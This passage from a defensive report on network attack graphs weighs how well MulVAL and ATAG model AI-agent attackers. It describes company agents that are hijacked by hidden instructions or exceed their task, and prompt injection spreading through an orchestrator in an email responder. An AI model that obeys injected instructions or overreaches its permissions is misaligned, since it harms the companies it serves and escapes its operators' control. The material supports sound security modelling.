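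| Assumption | Outsider using agents | Company agent steered by an outsider | Company agent exceeding its task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known starting location | Fits if the graph includes suppliers | The outsider sends text from outside, but the agent acts from inside | The agent starts inside, with its own permissions |
| Known flaws | Weaker, because agents can find new ones | A model's weakness to hidden instructions is not an ordinary software flaw | The agent may need no flaw, or may find a new one |
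| Abilities never lost | Fits best when the attack is faster than the response | Doubtful, because the agent may obey once and refuse the next time | Doubtful, because the behaviour varies between runs |
| Unlimited time and effort | Closer to the truth than for human intruders | Fits a persistent outsider better than the agent | Too strong, because the agent normally stops when its task ends |

The analyst chooses the starting location, which is the internet in the three-machine example. That may be too narrow even for an ordinary outsider. Todd stresses in *FBI ARTEX Alert* that intruders using ARTEX often got in through trust that organisations had already granted, and Cathedral's agents got in through suppliers' software. A graph that starts only from the public internet can miss both kinds of attack unless it also includes the suppliers and their connections.

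A company agent that exceeds its task is also difficult to represent. In MulVAL, the administrator has to mark somebody as malicious. If an agent misbehaves in one run out of a hundred, the administrator must either mark it as malicious and assume that it will misuse every permission it has, or leave it unmarked and assume that it will misuse none.

The assumption about known flaws was already weak before agents because scanners miss many flaws, and it is weaker now that AI has helped double the number of disclosures in a year. Ou and colleagues partly addressed this in 2005 by assuming an undiscovered flaw in each program in turn. But their analysis would miss an attack that needs undiscovered flaws in two programs, because it assumes only one at a time. Assuming such flaws also doesn't help find attacks that rely on permissions alone, as in the GitHub example.

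Monotonicity, the assumption that an attacker keeps every ability it gains, ignores how defenders respond. In the Cathedral test, Anthropic closed the access on the day it found out, but in a logical attack graph the intruder would still have it. This matters less if the intruder has already copied the data. The FBI notes that ARTEX produces a lot of suspicious traffic that may set off alarms, but works so fast that defenders have little time to coordinate a response. Monotonicity can therefore be a better approximation for a fast attacker than for a slow one.

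A true-or-false fact is a worse approximation when an outsider is steering the agent, because it treats an occasional lapse as an ability that the outsider keeps permanently. The outsider's control may end when the agent starts another task, unless the agent has stored the instruction in its memory.

The assumption that attackers will make unlimited effort used to be the most obvious exaggeration in attack graphs. The teams in the Swedish exercise did not try most of the attacks that MulVAL predicted. Agents make it easier to keep trying. The FBI says that ARTEX is good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services, and that small groups can use it to run several campaigns at once. Attacks that were once too tedious may therefore be worth trying.

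Agents still cost money to run. Greig reports that Amazon found some groups using ARTEX to steal keys to AI models, then using those keys to pay for the agents that searched for more keys. An attacker with no limit on effort would not need to do this.

### Why speed adds no new goals

Speed alone does not change which goals an attacker can reach in a logical attack graph. In the three-machine example, the attacker can take over the workstation if S ∧ (M ∨ F) is true. The variables stand for facts about flaws, connections and permissions, none of which involve time, so the graph is the same whether an intruder needs three hours or three weeks.

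An attacker's skill in combining attack steps doesn't change a logical attack graph, because the graph already assumes an attacker who can do this perfectly. The skill still matters in practice. Anthropic's *Attack navigator* argues that the software built around a model will increasingly set the most dangerous attackers apart, because it lets them link the stages of an attack without human help.

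New facts do change the graph. Suppose the administrator has patched the web server program, so the attacker can reach port 80 but do nothing more. If an agent then finds another remotely exploitable flaw in the program, both original routes to the workstation reopen. A new starting position can have the same effect. If the attacker already controls the web server through a supplier that maintains it, both routes are open despite the patch.

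An agent that works quickly may find a new flaw sooner, but the flaw adds the same path to the graph as it would if a person had found it after a year of work.

An attacker's speed matters more for the defenders' response and for short-lived permissions, which a fast agent could use before they expire but a slower intruder might miss. A graph that includes such a permission already treats it as usable.

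### What researchers have published

Researchers have been able to represent attackers with different skills since Swiler and Phillips' 1998 proposal. *ATAG*, in its review of earlier work, notes that logical attack graphs can represent skill by making a capability a precondition of an exploit. The engine then derives the result of the exploit only for an attacker who has the capability, so the same network can have a small graph for a beginner and a larger one for an expert.

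A capability precondition only partly suits an AI attacker, because it is either met or not, while an agent may manage an exploit in one run and fail in the next. Software like ARTEX also reduces the difference between beginners and experts. The FBI says that people with minimal technical expertise can use it for complex intrusions, and researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet by early November. A graph drawn for an unskilled attacker could therefore leave out attacks that such a person can now carry out. ATAG mentions capability preconditions only as background, and none of its own published rules has a condition for the attacker's skill.

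ATAG also suggests that attack graphs could help simulate adaptive adversaries, who repeatedly probe a system for weaknesses. The nodes and links would represent the agents' tool use, memory updates and changing internal states, and the attacker's strategy would be a path through the graph. The idea takes up one paragraph in a list of possible uses, and neither case study evaluates it. It also concerns adversaries who attack agents, and these adversaries could be people.

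A simulation that followed every agent's internal state over time could also bring back the explosion in size that MulVAL avoids.

Alhindi, and separately Lv and colleagues, have tested parts of the problem for steered agents by running attacks that their graphs predicted. In both studies, the graphs represent the agent as something an attack passes through and leave out the attacker's own planning.

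No tested attack-graph model is known for an outsider who uses AI agents, or for a company agent that exceeds its task, although one may exist. Holm and Helgeson measured how many machines automated attack programs could take over, which tested the programs, not a graph. Sommestad and Sandström checked a graph's predictions against real intrusions, but their attackers were two teams of people. No comparable test with AI agents as the attackers is known.

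## Ranking the paths and choosing what to fix

Since a company can rarely block every attack in its graph, its administrators need to know which changes would help most. Researchers have published ways to shorten the graph, score the paths and test a repair before making it. The scores depend on estimates, so they can be less precise than they look.

### Trimming and grouping

In *Improving Attack Graph Visualization through Data Reduction and Attack Grouping*, Homer, Varikuti and colleagues use a simplified version of a real network that includes a power grid's control system. An attacker on the internet wants to control a server that sends commands to equipment such as turbines. The only way into the control network is through the Citrix server, a machine in the office network that staff can use to run programs remotely.

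MulVAL's graph of this network includes steps that lead away from the goal. For example, an attacker who controls an office workstation can attack the company's public web server. But to reach the workstation, the attacker must already have broken into the outer zone, which contains the web server. The step would work, but it does not help an administrator understand how the control network is at risk.

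Homer and colleagues find such steps with dominators, a concept from graph theory. Zone A dominates zone B if every route from the attacker's starting point to B passes through A. Their program removes any step from B back to A, because the attacker has already been in A. It also removes a step into a zone if every route from that zone to the goal leads back through the zone the attacker just left. A simpler program could keep only the steps that bring the attacker closer to the goal, but it would discard longer attacks that may be easier or harder to detect.

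Trimming left three main routes to the Citrix server. One went through the web server and the file server. The other two started at the VPN server, which staff use to connect from outside, and one of these also passed through a workstation.

In the trimmed graph, arrows led to the Citrix server from the VPN server, the workstations and the file server. All three represented the same attack using a compromised employee account, and the arrow from the file server also represented a Trojan horse. The program replaces the repeated account attack with a single node, so an administrator can see that securing one account would close most of the ways into the Citrix server.

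The trimmed graph is meant to help people understand the problem, and Homer and colleagues warn that the removed steps still matter when choosing countermeasures. For example, if the company blocked traffic from the internet to the web server, an attacker could still reach that server from a workstation, but the trimmed graph would not show this path. An administrator should therefore test a fix on the full graph.

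### From severity ratings to probabilities

A simple way to rank networks or paths is to count the paths and their steps. *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (2016) criticises such measures because they ignore how hard each flaw is to exploit and how the paths depend on one another. It recommends Bayesian networks, graphs that show how the probability of one event depends on others.

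The probabilities usually come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. Part of the rating is the complexity of the attack. *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Singhal and Ou, 2011) converts this to the probability that an attack works once all its conditions hold: 0.2 for high complexity, 0.6 for medium and 0.9 for low. The paper gives no measurements to support these values.

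If only one path leads to a target, the chance of reaching it is the product of the probabilities of each step. In one example, an attacker has to exploit a flaw in a web server (probability 0.2) and then one in a database server (0.6), so the chance of reaching the database is 0.12. The database flaw has a severity score of 8.5, but it adds little risk because it is hard to reach.

A larger example adds office workstations with a browser flaw. The attacker can lure an employee to a malicious website, or take over the company's own site and wait for an employee to visit. To test each repair, Singhal and Ou change the input and recompute the probability that an attacker takes over each machine.

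| Change | Database server | Web server | Workstations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Patch the web server | 0.43 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Patch the database server | 0 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Patch the workstations | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Block traffic from the workstations to the database server | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

Patching the web server does little to protect the database, because most of the risk comes through the workstations. Blocking the workstations' connection to the database protects it as much as patching every workstation would. Patching the database server protects it best but means taking it out of service for a while.

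The table's workstation probability after the web server is patched seems to be wrong. It should fall to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, because the attacker can no longer use the company's site to infect workstations. The database figure in the same row, 0.43, is consistent with 0.72.

The 0.8 in that calculation is the chance that an employee visits a malicious site, which the administrator has to estimate. If the administrator entered 0.4 instead, the database server's initial probability would fall from 0.47 to 0.29, but the repairs would keep the same order. The ranking of the repairs is therefore more reliable here than the probabilities.

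### Counting a shared step once

Suppose every attack on a network begins with the same step, after which the attacker can choose between two second steps. Each of the three steps has an independent 0.5 chance of working. The attacker needs the first step and at least one of the others, so the chance of success is

0.5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.375.

Each path on its own has a chance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Treating the two paths as independent would give

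1 − (1 − 0.25)² = 0.4375.

This is too high because it counts the first step twice, as though the attacker could fail at it on one path and succeed on the other.

The mistake can be much larger. *Measuring the Overall Security of Network Configurations Using Attack Graphs*, by Wang, Singhal and Jajodia, treats the effort of each attack step as an electrical resistance. Steps in a row add up, and alternative routes combine in parallel, so each extra route makes the attack easier. In the paper's example, three paths with resistances of 13, 16 and 23 all end with the same exploit, which has a resistance of 10. Counting shared steps once gives a total of 11.9. Treating the paths as separate gives about 5.5, which is too low because every attacker has to carry out the final exploit, and that alone has a resistance of 10.

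Loops cause a similar problem, because an attacker's control of a machine could appear to raise its own probability. *Aggregating Vulnerability Metrics in Enterprise Networks using Attack Graphs* (Homer, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) describes a calculation that prevents this and also handles shared steps correctly.

### Flaws that succeed or fail together

Even when no step is counted twice, the probabilities can be wrong because success at one step makes another more likely. Zhang, Ou and colleagues found this in *An empirical study of a vulnerability metric aggregation method*, which scored seven working servers at Kansas State University. A server with 67 flaws in four programs scored 0.99, and one with four flaws in two programs scored 0.89. The other servers also scored close to 1, so the scores gave little help in deciding which to fix first.

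The system administrator pointed out that ten flaws in one program are less dangerous than one flaw in each of ten programs. An attacker who doesn't know the program well may be unable to exploit any of its flaws. The researchers therefore grouped the flaws by program and treated each group as a single chance. This changed the two servers' scores to 0.98 and 0.73.

The same applies to flaws on different machines. If an exploit has a 0.6 chance of working and the attacker needs it twice, Zhang and colleagues put the chance of it working both times close to 0.6, rather than the 0.36 that multiplying gives, because an attacker who has used it successfully once will probably succeed again.

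*Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (2016) also groups flaws on the same machine but, unlike the Kansas method, treats them as independent. If one program has four flaws, each with a 0.6 chance of being exploited, the chance that at least one exploit works is 0.97 under independence, compared with 0.6 under the Kansas method.

The Kansas scores were still too high after grouping. Most of the flaws could be exploited only if a user opened something harmful. The researchers had set the chance of that at 0.8, but people rarely used the affected programs on these servers.

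### How ATAG scores agents and paths

*ATAG* scores both agents and attack paths. An agent's score is its number of connections to other agents multiplied by the success rate of attacks on its model. In both case studies, every agent runs on the same model, so the ranking of agents would depend only on their number of connections. An agent with few connections would rank low even if it had dangerous tools.

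To score a path, ATAG starts with the success rate of each model weakness. At each rule, it multiplies the scores of all the inputs, including earlier conclusions, by a score for the rule itself. It reads the rule scores from a file, but the paper doesn't explain where they come from. If several rules lead to the same goal, the goal gets the highest of their scores. ATAG then sorts the paths by the score of their final goal.

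As an example, suppose a path has three steps, each with a success rate of 0.64, and the rules themselves have a score of 1. The path's score is

0.64 × 0.64 × 0.64 ≈ 0.26.

The 0.64 comes from a record in ATAG's database about a different model from the one in the case studies. The case studies don't report path scores.

If all three agents run on the same model, a message that deceives one may well deceive the others. If they always fail together, the attack's chance of success is 0.64, not 0.26. The score also leaves out repeated attempts. With five independent tries at the whole path, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − 0.26)⁵, or about 0.78.

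Because ATAG takes only the highest-scoring rule, alternative routes never add to the risk. In the earlier example with a shared first step, it would give 0.25 instead of 0.375.

Multiplying the inputs can also count a shared step more than once. In the email responder, the rule for a data leak requires three earlier conclusions, all of which depend on the orchestrator being vulnerable to prompt injection. If each of the six steps had a success rate of 0.64, counting each once would give 0.64⁶, or about 0.07. The published rules give 0.64¹⁰, or about 0.01, because they count the orchestrator's weakness four times and the fetching agent's twice. The data leak could therefore rank below less likely attacks whose rules overlap less.

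Version 0.8 of OWASP's severity score for AI agents instead rates one flaw at a time. It starts with the flaw's CVSS score and adds points for traits such as autonomy, access to tools and long-term memory, then lowers the result if the company has good safeguards. In one example, the score for a message that makes a chain of agents fail rises from 7.1 to 9.4 out of 10.

These scores cannot replace probabilities in an attack graph. OWASP says they indicate only an order, so nobody should average them or compare decimals within the same severity band. Its first four worked examples score between 9.4 and 10.0, all "Critical", so a company following this advice would treat them as equally urgent. Strong safeguards would lower a score of 9.9 ("Critical") to 6.6 ("Medium"), but that reduction is provisional because OWASP has yet to calibrate it with data from real systems.

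### Fixing the top path or a shared step

An administrator could block the paths in order of score, starting with the highest. In the example with three steps of 0.5, the two paths tie at 0.25. Blocking the second step of either path lowers the attacker's overall chance of success from 0.375 to 0.25, while blocking the shared first step lowers it to zero.

Shared steps are also good places for repairs that only make an attack harder. Halving the chance of the first step would lower the overall chance to about 0.19, while halving the chance of one of the second steps would lower it only to about 0.31.

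In the power-grid example, all the routes pass from the Citrix server to the data historian, a machine the attacker takes over through a flaw in its database program. Patching that flaw would block every route in the published graph. Alhindi made the same kind of repair by replacing the email agent with a simple program.

An administrator can also block a shared step without estimating any probabilities. However, this works only if the graph includes every route, and the company may need the shared connection for its work. Scores are more useful when no single complete repair is practical and the administrator has to choose among partial ones.

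### When not to rely on the graph

In an interview for *Attack path mapping gives AI security agents an edge* (2026), the head of SubImage, a startup that sells path-mapping tools, argues that defenders will keep losing as long as they think in lists while attackers think in graphs. The article gives no measurements to support this. The interview took place at an event sponsored by Neo4j, a graph database company and SubImage customer, and the outlet that published the article was a paid media partner of the event.

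Published research gives several reasons for caution, one of which is that the graph's input may be incomplete. In Singhal and Ou's table, the database server's risk falls to 0 after the patch, but this means only that the graph contains no other route to the server. Singhal and Ou list unknown flaws among the problems they had not solved, along with coarse severity ratings and the manual work of collecting details about exploits. Known flaws can be missing too, as they were in the Swedish exercise.

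An unexplained rule is another warning sign. The full graph of the power-grid network labels most steps, for example as "password sniffing", but leaves the descriptions of rules 12 and 13 blank. Both rules establish that a machine accepts remote logins, which several of the attacks require. Homer and colleagues themselves write that people can trust a tool only if they understand its output.

The scores also haven't been tested against real attacks. Zhang and colleagues compared theirs only with the administrator's judgement and the scan reports used to calculate the scores, so nobody knows whether an attacker would have succeeded more often against the server that scored 0.98 than against the one that scored 0.73.
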